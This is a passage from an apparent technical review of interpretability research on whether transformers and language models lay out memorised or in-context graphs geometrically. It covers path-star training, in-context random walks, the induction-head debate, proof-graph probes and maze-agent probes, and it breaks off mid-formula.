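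The analysis explains how edges can produce a global layout, but not why a transformer would learn one rather than a lookup table. These two kinds of memory compete in a transformer, but not in Node2Vec, which has no matrix W between its node vectors. The different eigenvectors also interact in a transformer. The transformers' layouts were less orderly than Node2Vec's, and the researchers conjecture that the transformers mix a geometry with a lookup table, but they have no way to measure how much of each a deep model uses.

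Later work supports the general idea that a model can store facts in its vectors. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer on random pairings of subjects with attributes. In their account, each subject's vector is a sum of its attributes' vectors, and the network that follows selects the requested attribute. They froze that network and gave the subjects suitable vectors for new pairings, which it recalled without further training. The network had therefore learned a general selection procedure instead of a table of facts. But each question needs only one fact, so the experiment doesn't test distances of several hops.

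### Checking the pictures

Plots of node vectors can make a layout look more global than it is. For example, the nodes of a path could have the vectors (1, 1, 0, 0, …), (0, 1, 1, 0, …), (0, 0, 1, 1, …) and so on. Each vector overlaps with its neighbours and is perpendicular to all the others, so the dot products show only which nodes share an edge. Software that flattens these vectors into a picture may still draw them as a smooth line, because it chains neighbours together.

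Noroozizadeh and colleagues therefore also plotted the cosine similarity of every pair of nodes, which would reveal this purely local arrangement. They also measured how much of the vectors lay along each Laplacian eigenvector. The geometric models' vectors were concentrated along a few eigenvectors, whereas random vectors would spread evenly over all of them.

The geometric margin is a further test for small networks with one layer between the node vectors. The researchers break the vectors into their main directions and delete every part of the layer that links one direction to another. For each node, they then subtract the highest score of any non-neighbour from the lowest score of any neighbour. The margin is the smallest of these differences. A positive margin means the network can still recover every edge, so the vectors must contain the graph. On the ring, the margin was 7.87 for the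 network that started with small vectors and −0.75 for the one that formed a lookup table. A negative margin is less conclusive, since a different middle layer might have recovered the edges. The margin depends only on edges, so even a high one doesn't show that the vectors record longer distances.

### Reverse edges and self-edges

The large path-star models needed training on each edge in both directions. When trained only on forward edges, from parent to child, the transformer failed to write paths between the root and the leaf in either direction. When trained only on backward edges, it could write paths from the leaf to the root, at least on the smaller graphs, but still failed to write them from the root to the leaf. Writing a path from leaf to root requires no planning, because each node has only one parent.

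The failure with forward edges resembles the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned to recall B from A can't recall A from B. The geometry may not have formed, or it may have formed but the model couldn't use it to retrieve the path. The small graphs suggest that the problem is retrieval, since their geometry formed with edges in one direction, but the researchers didn't settle the question for large graphs.

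The layout also depends on whether the training data includes self-edges, which allow a node to follow itself. A vector usually has a high dot product with itself, so a geometric model tends to predict that each node will follow itself. If the training data has no self-edges, that prediction is always wrong. Some models correct it by adding a zigzag pattern, which moves neighbours further apart and nodes separated by two hops closer together.

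The zigzag comes from an eigenvector of the adjacency matrix A. On the six-node ring, A has eigenvalues 2, 1, 1, −1, −1 and −2, and the eigenvector for −2 alternates between +1 and −1 around the ring. Its eigenvalue is as large in magnitude as the constant eigenvector's and larger than those of the two eigenvectors that make the hexagon. Adding a self-edge to every node adds 1 to each eigenvalue, giving 3, 2, 2, 0, 0 and −1, so the hexagon's eigenvalues (both 2) become larger in magnitude than the zigzag's (−1).

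In experiments on a ring, adding self-edges made the layout smoother and reduced the zigzag. Node2Vec models that use the same vectors for input and output don't zigzag even without self-edges, because they can't represent negative eigenvalues. When the zigzag appears, it can hide the hexagon from tests of raw distance, much as the calendar week hid the shuffled ring of weekdays. A probe could still find the hexagon.

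### When models miss routes they could have inferred

In *ALPINE*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on paths through a single directed graph of 100 to 500 nodes. Each example gave the start and target nodes before the path. The models learned which nodes shared an edge and which nodes had appeared on the way to each target, but they didn't learn that two known routes could join to make a longer one.

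In the paper's simplified one-layer model, the score for moving to node k is

M(current, k) + R(target, k).

Over training, M comes to record the edges that appear in the data, and R comes to record which nodes, other than the first, have appeared on a path to each target. If k never followed the current node in training, every training step lowers M(current, k), and the same is true of R for targets. Training does not reward the model for inferring missing entries.

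Suppose the training paths are 1→2→3 and 3→4→5, and the model has to get from 2 to 5. The correct next node is 3. M raises the score for 3 because the edge from 2 to 3 was in training, but R doesn't, because 3 appeared only as the start of a path to 5. Node 4 is raised by R but not by M. The model therefore has no good basis for choosing 3, although both halves of the route were in its training data.

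The full transformers behaved much the same way. In the one-layer models, reachable pairs that never appeared in training had almost the same weights as unreachable pairs. Accuracy was usually much lower when a route required joining several training paths, even with six layers and six attention heads.

Wang and colleagues also trained a model on the blocks-world puzzle with four blocks, which has 73 states. Its accuracy on unseen pairs of states was close to 100%, but none of those pairs required the kind of joining that had caused trouble before. The weights reproduced a gap in the training data. A tower of four blocks has only one possible move, so a path that never repeats a state can't pass through a tower on the way to another state. The weights therefore represented all 24 towers as unable to reach any other state.

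The two sets of findings probably reflect different training data more than a real conflict. The ALPINE models trained only on paths, so they saw each edge in one direction and always on the way to some target. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect that their separate edge examples made the difference. Their reverse-edge experiment supports this, because the large path-star models also failed when trained on edges in only one direction. ALPINE's mathematical result doesn't rule out a geometry either, since its simplified model gives each node its own fixed axis and has no node vectors that training could rearrange. But the studies also used different graphs and tasks. Adding edge pairs in both directions to ALPINE's training data would test the training-data explanation directly, though on a directed graph the model would also need a way to tell which direction is a legal move.

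### Learning an order in the weights or from the prompt

A simpler task makes it easier to compare memorised graphs with graphs in the prompt. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* studies transitive inference, which is concluding that A ranks above C from the facts that A ranks above B and B ranks above C. The researchers trained small transformers on a ranking of seven items, which is a path of seven nodes, to identify which of two neighbouring items ranked higher.

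When the ranking stayed the same throughout training, the model also ranked items that weren't neighbours, and did better the further apart they were. The main direction of variation in its final activations arranged the pairs by signed distance in the ranking. The other models saw a new ranking in every prompt, listed as neighbouring pairs. They answered questions about the listed pairs perfectly by finding and copying the answer, but failed on other pairs unless one of the items was at the top or bottom. Their activations weren't similarly arranged by distance.

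Models can infer distances from a prompt after suitable training. The same architecture learned to rank distant items when its training questions included them, and also when it was trained on a different task, working out a linear equation from examples in the prompt. That task involved no rankings, but it encouraged the model to give each item a number, and those numbers automatically put distant items in the right order. After this training, the model's activations arranged pairs by distance, and accuracy again rose with distance.

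The researchers found a related effect in seven large language models when they prompted each one to imagine the items on a number line or a circle before answering. The number line worked better than the circle for every model except the smallest, Gemma 1B. It helped most when the prompt's ranking contradicted what the models had learned in training, for example by ranking a goldfish as larger than a whale. The experiment measured only the models' answers, so it doesn't show whether the number-line prompt changed how their activations represented the items.

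## Pretrained models reading random walks on a graph

A general-purpose language model can pick up the layout of a graph from its prompt without training on graph problems. Park and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B long random walks through small graphs and found that its activations gradually came to resemble a map of each graph. Researchers disagree about whether the model uses this map, because it could also predict valid next steps by copying from earlier in the walk.

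### The graph-tracing task

Park and colleagues placed sixteen common words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid. They took a random walk from a random starting word, moving up, down, left or right at each step, and wrote down the words they landed on. The prompt contained only this list, which had up to about 1,400 words, and the model had to name a word that could come next. The researchers also used a hexagonal lattice of 30 words and a ring of ten words. For the ring, they listed random pairs of neighbours instead of taking a walk.

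Accuracy here is the total probability the model gives to valid next words. If the current word's neighbours are "bird" and "house", and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, its accuracy is 0.8. Spreading the probability evenly over the grid's sixteen words would score 0.19 on average, because a word has three neighbours on average. Llama reached about 0.90 after roughly 1,000 words.

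Each word's activations were averaged over the last 50 tokens and plotted on the first two principal components. In early layers, the words' ordinary meanings still influenced where they appeared. On one ring, for example, "apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6 but on opposite sides by layer 26, as in the graph. The grid also appeared clearly in late layers, though its outer rows and columns were squeezed together. Four other Llama and Gemma models gave similar results.

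The Dirichlet energy fell as the text got longer and reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues concluded that the model first learns the structure and can then make valid predictions.

The shuffled days of the week were an exception, because the layout still mostly followed the ordinary calendar. The new ring appeared in the third and fourth components, and the energy fell only in those two. The model's answers changed more completely than its activations did. At first it predicted days that are neighbours in the calendar, but it soon did so much less often, and eventually it named neighbours on the new ring.

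### The energy-minimisation hypothesis

Park and colleagues suggest that the model implicitly searches for a low-energy arrangement of the words as it reads. This would explain why the principal components resemble a spectral embedding, but it doesn't identify which parts of the network do the searching or explain why the energy stops falling before it reaches zero.

Llama's accuracy did not follow either of the two curves they calculated to test whether the model might simply repeat neighbours it had already seen. It rose slowly at first and then more steeply, and the change came later in larger graphs. The curves assume that words appear at random. The chance that a particular word has occurred at least once among l words is then 1 − ((n − 1)/n)ˡ, where n is the number of nodes. For a grid of 25 words, this is 87% after 50 words and 98% after 100. The chance that it has occurred at least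 twice is 60% after 50 words and 91% after 100.

This comparison rules out only copying that works perfectly after one or two examples. A real copying circuit may need many more examples before it outweighs the model's other predictions about the next word. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) repeats the task with smaller models and treats similar curves as markers of when copying becomes possible.

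Park and colleagues also compare the sudden rise in accuracy to percolation, in which edges are added to a graph at random until its separate pieces suddenly join into one large piece. They call the analogy loose. It fits the ring, where the prompt lists unrelated pairs, better than it fits the grid, where the prompt is a random walk and the edges crossed so far are always connected.

### Copying words and blending neighbours

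In the ICLR Blogposts article on induction circuits, Arditi argues that copying explains the accuracy and that the map is a by-product. A four-by-four grid has 24 edges, so the walk can make 48 different moves. After 1,000 words each move has occurred about 20 times, so an induction circuit has plenty of examples to copy.

To test this, Arditi ranked all 1,024 of Llama's attention heads by how strongly they behaved as induction heads or previous-token heads on repeated random text. Setting the outputs of the top-ranked heads to zero had these effects on the grid task:

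| Heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 |
| 4 strongest induction heads | about 0.60 |
| 32 strongest induction heads | about 0.40 |
| 2 strongest previous-token heads | below 0.60 |
| 32 strongest previous-token heads | about 0.30 |

Without the 32 previous-token heads, the grid in the activations broke up and accuracy levelled off with more text. The grid stayed visible and accuracy kept improving when the 32 induction heads were missing instead.

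Removing the previous-token heads destroys the grid, but it also removes the information that induction heads need to find the right word to copy. Either loss could explain the fall in accuracy, so the experiment doesn't establish that the grid is unnecessary.

Arditi's explanation for the map is neighbour mixing. Previous-token heads blend each word's activation with information about the word before it, which is always a neighbour. Averaging over many occurrences of a word therefore gives its own vector plus roughly the average of its neighbours' vectors:

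ẽᵢ = eᵢ + (1/|N(i)|) × the sum of eⱼ over all j in N(i),

where eᵢ is the original vector for word i, N(i) is its set of neighbours, and |N(i)| is their number. Arditi gave each of the sixteen words a random vector of 4,096 numbers and applied this formula once. The first two principal components of the random vectors formed a shapeless cloud, but those of the mixed vectors formed a clear grid.

Llama's individual activations showed the same kind of blending. The activation for "math" tended to lie between the average activations for "math" and the word before it, whether that word was "plane" or "egg".

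The formula is much simpler than the real network. An attention head can't add an exact copy of the previous word's activation, because it first compresses the activation into far fewer dimensions. The network also has many heads and layers, and other transformations between them. Previous-token heads are active from the start of the text, so Arditi's model doesn't explain why the grid takes hundreds of words to become clear.

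### How much distance one round of mixing records

A single round of mixing produces a convincing map even though the full vectors record almost nothing about long distances. Suppose the words on a large ring start with perpendicular vectors of length 1. Every pair then has a squared distance of 2. After one round of mixing, the squared distances are:

| Hops | Squared distance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
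| 2 | 2.5 |
| 3 or more | 3 |

Words one or two hops apart share some original vectors in their mixtures. Words farther apart share none, so their mixtures are all equally far apart.

On the ten-word ring, the first two principal components of the mixed vectors nonetheless form a regular ten-sided polygon, with opposite words farthest apart. The plot seems to show distances of up to five hops because it omits 40% of the variation, which exactly cancels the differences in distance beyond two hops.

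Scores calculated from the full vectors can also look good. On a four-by-four grid, one round of mixing gives a correlation of about 0.82 between vector distance and hop distance, and lowers the normalised energy from 0.200 to about 0.11. High correlations in a language model therefore don't show that it represents the whole graph. Comparing only pairs at least three hops apart would be more informative, preferably on a ring, where every word has the same number of neighbours. If vector distance still rose with the number of hops among these pairs, one round of mixing couldn't fully explain the result.

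After a second round, each word's vector includes words two hops away, so distances between vectors can differ for pairs up to four hops apart. Each further round extends this range, and a network with 32 layers could perform many rounds.

### A theory of repeated mixing

Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025), in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, worked out what repeated mixing would do. They assumed each layer's attention is a blend of four patterns, in which a word attends to earlier occurrences of itself, to its neighbours, to all words, or to the first token of the text. In the models they checked, these patterns accounted for more than 70% of attention connections.

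They argue first that the activations for different occurrences of a word become more alike as the text grows, with the remaining difference at position k shrinking at least as fast as 1/√k. This may be one reason the map takes a long text to form. They then argue that each layer replaces a word's vector with a mixture of its own vector and its neighbours' vectors. Attending to all words or to the first token adds the same vector to every word, which doesn't change the distances between them.

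Suppose a layer on the six-node ring gives half its attention to the word itself and half to its neighbours. This averaging multiplies the two patterns that form the hexagon by 0.75, the next two by 0.25, and the one that alternates around the ring by 0. After three such layers, the hexagon's patterns have shrunk to 0.42 of their original size and the next two to 0.016. Averaging alone has therefore made the hexagon's patterns 27 times stronger relative to the next two.

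Yang and colleagues prove a general version of this result. As the text and the number of layers grow, patterns that change quickly across the graph vanish relative to those that change slowly. The proof allows other transformations between attention layers, as long as they don't favour the fast patterns too strongly. However, it treats the attention patterns as given, and its main version leaves out the residual stream's running sum.

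The theory also explains why the energy falls without reaching zero. When Yang and colleagues rescaled Llama's activations to the same total size at every layer, the overall energy fell from layer to layer, but the energy in the slowest patterns rose. They also attribute the squeezed edges of the grid to attention, because a word the walk visits more often gets more weight in its neighbours' mixtures.

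They suggest that words lose their ordinary meanings in the same way, because much of that meaning varies quickly across the new graph. The weekday example shows that this loss depends on how the old and new arrangements fit together. Suppose the new ring joins every second day (Monday, Wednesday, Friday, Sunday and so on), so that one trip around it goes twice around the calendar. One round of Arditi's mixing multiplies the new ring's pattern by 1.62 and the calendar's by 0.78. If the calendar pattern starts with more than about four times as much variation as the new ring's, it will still dominate after one round.

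If the new ring joined every third day instead, mixing would multiply the calendar's pattern by only 0.10, so the calendar should nearly disappear. Running the experiment with both rings would test whether mixing determines which arrangement dominates.

Yang and colleagues tested a different prediction by making the walk jump to a random word 1% of the time. With enough text, Llama stopped predicting invalid moves, as the theory implies. But copying could produce the same result, because real neighbours follow a word far more often than random words do, so a circuit that favours the most frequent successor would also stop predicting the random jumps.

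### Removing the map

If the map is only a by-product, deleting it shouldn't affect the model's answers. Ransome, in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, reproduced Park and colleagues' grid and found recognisable layouts for several new graphs. One looked like a flat projection of a three-dimensional shape, so plotting only two components can hide part of a layout. Matsutani and colleagues allowed for this by using a four-dimensional probe, instead of a two-dimensional one, for a torus, which is a grid whose opposite sides are joined. Each direction on a torus is a ring and needs two coordinates.

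Ransome also checked whether the map always occupies the same directions in Llama's activations. The directions were approximately the same when the words and their positions stayed the same, but they barely overlapped when the same words moved to new positions. Neighbour mixing predicts this, because a word's new vector depends on which words are next to it.

Ransome then combined the map's directions from ten walks on the same grid and removed the three main ones from the activations. Accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%, while removing three random directions left it at 89.7%. Removing heads as well lowered accuracy further:

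| Removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Three map directions | 69.5% |
| 2 strongest copying heads | about 55% |
| 32 strongest copying heads | 28% |
| 32 strongest copying heads and three map directions | 20% |
| (Even guessing among the sixteen words) | 18.8% |

Ransome's "copy heads" seem to be Arditi's previous-token heads, since removing the same number of either kind has nearly the same effects. (In Arditi's experiment, removing previous-token heads destroyed the map. Ransome mistakenly attributes this to removing induction heads.) Ransome concludes that the map is a large part of how copy heads help the model.

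The result is evidence that the map has some effect, but removing random directions is a weak control. Three random directions out of 4,096 contain on average less than 0.1% of the variation between words, while the map's directions contain much more. Removing the map's directions may therefore make the words harder to tell apart, which would disrupt copying even if the model never used the distances. A better control would remove three directions that separate the words equally well but don't follow the grid.

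In a more specific test, Park and colleagues moved the current word's activation to another word's position on the map. On the grid, changing two components made the model's top answer a neighbour of the new word 57% of the time, compared with 16% for a random edit. Changing three raised this to 68%. On the hexagonal lattice, the figures were 30% for two components and 42% for three, compared with 6% for a random edit. Park and colleagues say the map has some causal effect but does not fully explain the predictions. As with the ring, the edits may have worked by changing which word the model recognised.

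### Tasks that need more than copying

A map should be most useful to a model when the answer isn't already in the text. Lepori and colleagues tested this with their four Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 models. In their simpler experiment, the models failed to continue a walk from the user's message, which fits the copying explanation well. An induction head can match the current word to its earlier occurrences when the walk is in the model's own reply, because that word is the last token. If the walk is in the user's message, the last token before the answer is a formatting token, and its earlier occurrences don't lead back to the current word's neighbours.

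In the second experiment, the model read a walk followed by examples of a rule. Each example paired a word with the one directly below it on the grid, or with the one two rows below. The model then had to apply the rule to a new word. It can't solve the two-step rule by copying from the walk, because the two words in each pair never appear next to each other there.

The open models scored about 40% on the four-by-four grid with both rules and generally did poorly on the other graphs. For the one-step rule, 40% is only slightly better than choosing any neighbour seen in the walk, which would score 33% on this grid, 31% on a five-by-five grid and slightly over 50% on a line.

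The score on the two-step rule was 40%, but another shortcut would score 33% without any map. The rule has only eight possible pairs on this grid, which use every word exactly once, and the prompt shows six of them. Besides the word in the question, only three words haven't appeared in an example. Choosing one of them at random would be right 33% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing any of the sixteen words.

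The models could learn the rule. When Lepori and colleagues listed every word's coordinates instead of giving a walk, accuracy was usually much higher, and some models scored above 75% on the four-by-four grid. The map was also weaker in the examples, where the models had to use it, than in the walk, as shown by the higher normalised energy of the same words' activations in the examples. Longer walks didn't help, nor did showing the models several completed versions of the task first.

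Lepori and colleagues then gave the rule task to GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which write out their reasoning before answering. Some did fairly well on lines, but all did very badly on grids. Both Gemini models solved the task almost perfectly when given the coordinates, so the difficulty was in working out the grid from the walk or in using it afterwards. They could often recognise from a walk that the words formed a four-by-four or five-by-five grid, but the test didn't check whether they could place each word correctly. Telling the models the size of the grid improved their accuracy but didn't make it perfect. These models date from 2025, so the results don't show what the best models can do now.

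The results for reasoning models also provide little evidence about distances between activations, because the researchers had no access to the activations. A model can write down edges and search through them as it reasons. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one form a map of the graph could take, in which each edge is stored as two symbols and the relation between them. It also notes that written reasoning can change the map while the model is using it. A model could use this kind of map to plan even if nearby states did not have nearby activations.

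Matsutani and colleagues disagree with Lepori and colleagues about the open models, concluding that a few worked examples can get a model to use the map it has formed. Their main experiments used Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on five different grids, and they report consistent results from Llama, Gemma and Ministral models, including when they edited the activations. The disagreement may arise because the Qwen3 models were base models, trained only to continue text, while Lepori and colleagues tested models trained further to follow instructions. Running both sets of prompts on the base and instruction-trained versions of one model would help settle this.

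### Predicting moves the model never saw

The best evidence against simple copying comes from Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*. They gave Gemma-2-27B walks on a hidden four-by-four grid in which each node had four related words, such as animals or foods. The text showed only one randomly chosen word from each node visited, so the model had to work out which groups of words were neighbours.

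For some pairs of neighbouring nodes, the researchers left out certain word-to-word transitions. For example, "bread" might never follow "dog" in the text, although foods followed other animals. After about 2,000 tokens, the model favoured the missing transitions over invalid ones much more strongly than it did near the start of the text. This preference was about 0.8 standard deviations weaker than its preference for transitions it had seen. A circuit that only recalls what followed the exact word "dog" couldn't produce a preference for the missing transitions.

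But a slightly more flexible copying circuit could. Because the words at each node have similar meanings, "dog" could lead an induction head to earlier occurrences of "cat", and the foods that followed "cat" would make "bread" more likely. The model would then be copying between categories it had learned in training. If the words at each node were unrelated, the model would have to learn the groups from the walk itself.

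Hosseini and colleagues also tested for copying on an ordinary six-by-six grid. They asked whether the model predicted a five-word walk better if the same walk had appeared once earlier in the text, and found almost no difference. This suggests that the model wasn't relying on copying long sequences, but it is weaker evidence against copying single moves. The grid has 120 possible moves, so in a text of about 1,000 words each has already appeared eight or nine times, and one more example should make little difference.

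The researchers measured how straight a path the activations followed, rather than graph distance. They took the change in activation from each word to the next and calculated the angle between successive changes, with smaller angles meaning a straighter path. The paths became straighter as the text grew, and this straightening was associated with better predictions on both the ordinary and hidden grids. But the researchers didn't edit the activations to test whether straightening causes better predictions. A straight path could also pass through states in the right order without the distances between them matching the graph.

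Kowalyshyn and colleagues, who mixed grid and ring walks in one text, also argue that copying can't explain everything the model does. These results and Ransome's experiment make it unlikely that exact copying is the whole explanation. None of them shows that the model compares distances of several hops, since predicting the next word requires only knowing which words or groups are neighbours.

### Belief states are a different kind of structure

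Activations can have an orderly shape that reflects a hidden process without representing distances in a graph. One example is the belief state, which lists the probability that the process is in each of its hidden states. Balcells and colleagues looked for belief states in models reading strings of letters, where an ideal predictor updates these probabilities after every letter.

Suppose a process has two hidden states. It prints F 80% of the time in the first state and 20% of the time in the second, and otherwise prints Q. After each letter, it has a 10% chance of switching states. A predictor that begins with a 50% belief in the first state should raise it to 80% after seeing F, then lower it to 74% to allow for a switch. If Q comes next, the belief falls to 43%. In general, the new belief is

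ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (the sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾),

where η is the list of current probabilities and the entry of T⁽ˣ⁾ in row i and column j is the probability that a process in state i prints letter x and moves to state j.

Across 40 such processes and six language models, linear probes recovered these probabilities with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer. The models also used this information, since inserting an unrelated belief made their predictions much worse, while inserting the correct one left them about as good as before.

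The distance between two belief states depends on how much their probabilities differ, not on the number of moves between hidden states. In the example, a single letter shifts the belief by 24 or 31 percentage points, even though the process may have stayed in the same state.

Belief states can't explain Park and colleagues' map either. Each word in their walks identifies the current node, so the belief gives that node a probability of 1 and every other node 0. Any two of these beliefs are √2 apart, whether the nodes are neighbours or at opposite corners of the grid. Representing the probabilities of the next word wouldn't produce the map, because words two steps apart on a grid share at least one neighbour and neighbouring words share none. Words two steps apart would therefore be closer together than neighbours.

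## Probes for distance in reasoning steps, planning problems and agents

A model has more reason to represent distances of several steps in proofs, delivery plans and mazes than in random walks, because the best next step in these tasks depends on the steps that follow. Researchers have trained probes that recover such distances from activations in proofs and mazes. However, the raw distance between activations, without a trained probe, doesn't track the length of a plan, and agents often choose a worse move even when a probe can recover the better one from their activations.

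### Distances between the steps of a proof

Zhong and colleagues worked mainly with logic puzzles from the ProofWriter dataset. Each puzzle lists facts and rules in English, and the task is to decide whether a further statement follows from them. A proof forms a directed acyclic graph, with an edge from each premise to the conclusion it helps establish.

In one of their examples, Fiona is green, and anyone green is young. Anyone green and young is smart, anyone smart is red, and anyone green and red is nice, so Fiona is nice. "Fiona is green" has an edge straight to "Fiona is nice", so the hop distance between them is 1. The researchers instead define distance as the length of the longest path, which is 4 here, because Fiona must be red as well as green to be nice, and it takes three steps to establish that she is red.

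This measure can break the triangle inequality. Suppose one route from a premise to the answer takes two steps and another takes five. The statement in the middle of the short route is at distance 1 from both the premise and the answer, but they are at distance 5 from each other. No three points can have those distances. They can't be squared distances either, because the premise and the answer would be √5, or about 2.24, apart, and two points that are each at distance 1 from a third can be at most 2 apart.

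The probe's output need not behave like a distance either, because its weights can be negative. With weights of 2 and −1, the probe predicts a distance of −1 between two vectors that differ by 1 in the first coordinate and by 3 in the second.

The researchers gave a Qwen3 model the puzzle followed by a single statement, then averaged the activations over the statement's tokens to get a vector for it. The input never included a proof. Besides the distance probe, they trained one probe to predict a statement's depth (how far along the proof it comes) and another to predict whether two statements are connected by an edge.

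In Qwen3-14B, all three probes did best around layer 25 of 40. They clearly beat probes fitted to word counts and probes fitted to statements without their puzzles. With shuffled labels, the correlations for depth and distance were close to zero. Zhong and colleagues combined the three probes to reconstruct whole proofs. In one example, the probes at layer 22 recovered five of the six true edges and added few false ones.

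The distance probe may nonetheless be reading little more than depth. Let d(u, v) be the longest path from u to v, and let s be the final answer. The difference in depth between u and v is d(u, s) − d(v, s). Going from u to v and then on to s is one way of getting from u to s, so

d(u, v) ≤ d(u, s) − d(v, s).

The two sides are equal whenever v lies on a longest path from u to the answer, as it does for every pair of steps in the proof about Fiona. A probe could therefore predict many distances by subtracting one step's depth from another's.

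Testing pairs in separate branches would expose this shortcut, but the researchers left them out because no directed path connects the two nodes. For example, two premises of the same conclusion can have a depth difference of 0 even though they are two hops apart when edge direction is ignored.

Differences in depth also predict most edges. In the test set, 90% of pairs of statements one level apart share an edge, compared with 11% of pairs two levels apart. Joining every pair one level apart would find 82% of the edges between statements up to five levels apart. The probes therefore give good evidence that the model represents a statement's depth in a proof, which isn't obvious from the statement's words, but weaker evidence that it represents distances between statements.

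Zhong and colleagues also measured the accuracy of the recovered graph as Qwen3-14B wrote out its reasoning. At first, accuracy was about the same whether the final answer turned out right or wrong. As the text grew, accuracy rose for the right answers and barely changed for the wrong ones. But a model that is reasoning correctly writes down the steps of the proof, so its activations may reflect the text it has already produced.

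### Steering towards the correct proof

The researchers then edited activations in Qwen3-4B to test whether the graph affects the answer. They let the model write 384 tokens, found where it had mentioned statements from the proof, and changed the activations there so that the three probes' predictions moved towards the correct graph. The change was at most 0.1% of the activations' size. The model then continued writing.

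They did this on 121 puzzles that the model had originally got wrong and 121 that it had got right, running each three times:

| Edits | Correct on puzzles first answered wrongly | Correct on puzzles first answered rightly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47 of 363 | 332 of 363 |
| After 384 tokens | 63 | 331 |
| After 384 and 1,024 tokens | 71 | 336 |
| After 384, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens | 73 | 334 |

Accuracy rose from 13% to 20% on the first group and didn't fall on the second. The edited directions therefore probably matter to the model's reasoning, but the result doesn't show whether distance in particular does, because the edit targeted depth, distance and adjacency together, with equal weight.

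The edit also requires knowing the correct proof, so it may have given the model information about which statements belong together rather than strengthening a structure that was already there. The edited model was compared only with the unedited one. Steering towards a wrong proof, with edits of the same size, would show whether the improvement depends on using the correct graph.

### Raw distance and plan length

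Shlomi and colleagues found almost no correlation between plan length and the cosine distance between activation vectors (1 minus their cosine similarity) after controlling for prompt length. They tested this on nine planning problems, including ferrying cars and delivering packages, before building their own planning system. If activations had been laid out like a planning graph, a planner could have compared a state's vector directly with the goal's vector instead of using a probe.

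The vectors came from four models of very different sizes. MPNet (110 million parameters) and BGE-M3 (568 million) turn texts into vectors for comparing their meaning. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.3-70B are general language models. The researchers give no exact coefficients, so any small differences between the models are unknown.

Their later measurements suggest why the correlation is so weak. One action usually changes only a few facts in a long description, and most of the text, which covers the problem and its goal, stays the same. In BGE-M3, the vectors for consecutive states had a cosine similarity of 0.997 to 0.999. The researchers also shuffled the order of the facts in a description, which leaves the state unchanged. In the three problems they checked, shuffling moved the vector an average of 1.13 times as far as a real action did, so two descriptions of the same state can lie farther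 apart than descriptions of two states one move apart.

The vectors do contain information about the states, though. Shlomi and colleagues trained a small network to predict the next state's vector from the vectors for the current state and an action, then looked for the closest matches among 128 real states. With Llama-3.3-70B's vectors, the correct state was among the five closest 99.7% of the time when the network had trained on other moves from the same problem, compared with 3.9% by chance.

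Accuracy fell to 54.6% on new problems of a familiar kind and to 6.6% on a new kind. On three of the nine kinds of problem, word counts did better than Llama's vectors on new problems, at 79.1% compared with 56.8%. Small changes of state are evidently harder to generalise from when they are represented by the language model's vectors than by word counts. This may be partly because the descriptions follow a fixed template, so each action adds and removes the same few words.

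### Distance and plans before and after reasoning

An agent's prompt contains both the current state and the goal, so the model can compute something about the distance between them before it answers. Arghal and colleagues probed GPT-OSS-20B for this distance information in fully visible mazes drawn as text, on square grids with 7 to 15 cells per side. They recorded activations at the last few tokens of the prompt, and again at the last few tokens after the model had written out its reasoning but before it gave its move.

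Reasoning changed what the probes could recover:

| Measure | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in distance to goal, linear probe | 3.40 steps | 3.13 steps |
| R² for distance, linear probe | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Average error in distance to goal, small neural network | 3.16 steps | 2.67 steps |
| R² for distance, small neural network | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Next move decoded correctly | 41.5% | 66.49% |
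| Maze cells decoded correctly | about 75% | about 60% |

Arghal and colleagues conclude that reasoning gives the model a more accurate representation of distance. The average errors support this, but the neural network probe's R² fell. Large errors affect R² more than they affect the average error, so the probe probably became more accurate on most mazes and made worse mistakes on a few. The probes account for less than half of the variation in distance.

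The recovered distance may not account for walls. In the decoded maps, the agent and the goal were on average less than two cells from their true positions, even on the largest grids, but the probe often missed walls. A distance probe could do fairly well using only the two positions. Testing it on pairs of positions with equal Manhattan distances would show whether it also uses the walls.

The researchers also report that a linear probe decoded 39.1% of cells on 11-by-11 grids, compared with 75.7% for a neural network, and suggest that the model stores the maze non-linearly. But their linear probe could not have worked however the model stored the maze. Its input was the activation and a cell's two coordinates, and a linear score adds a separate contribution from each. The difference in score between any two cells is therefore the same in every maze, so the probe cannot mark the goal in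 one corner of one maze and in a different corner of another.

To decode plans, Arghal and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the agent's next ten moves from the same activations. The decoder predicted all ten at once, so it could not use its first guess to work out the second. It predicted the first one to four moves better from activations taken after reasoning. For sequences of five or more moves, it did better with activations from before reasoning, getting the first five moves right 7.3% of the time and the first seven 3.8% of the time.

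Random guessing would get five moves right about 0.1% of the time, but guessing one direction and repeating it would do better, because paths through corridors often repeat the same move. There were also only 300 test runs, so 3.8% is about 11 of them. The drop in map accuracy is stronger evidence that reasoning shifts the activations from a broad picture of the maze towards the immediate move.

Even 66.49% for the next move is surprisingly low, because by the end of its reasoning the model usually assigns one move a probability close to 1. The decoder's errors must therefore come mostly from the decoder itself or from reading the wrong tokens or layer.

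### A distance map that includes obstacles

*Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that a model can represent distances around obstacles. It tested GPT-OSS-20B and two Qwen2.5 models (7 and 32 billion parameters) on 1,400 five-by-five grids. Each model acted as an agent with 24 moves to reach a goal. The agent saw only the four cells next to it, but the prompt listed every free cell and obstacle found so far.

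The researchers measured each move by the number of steps that would remain after it, on the map as known so far and with unexplored cells counted as free. The value of move a in state s is

V(s, a) = −d(s′, g),
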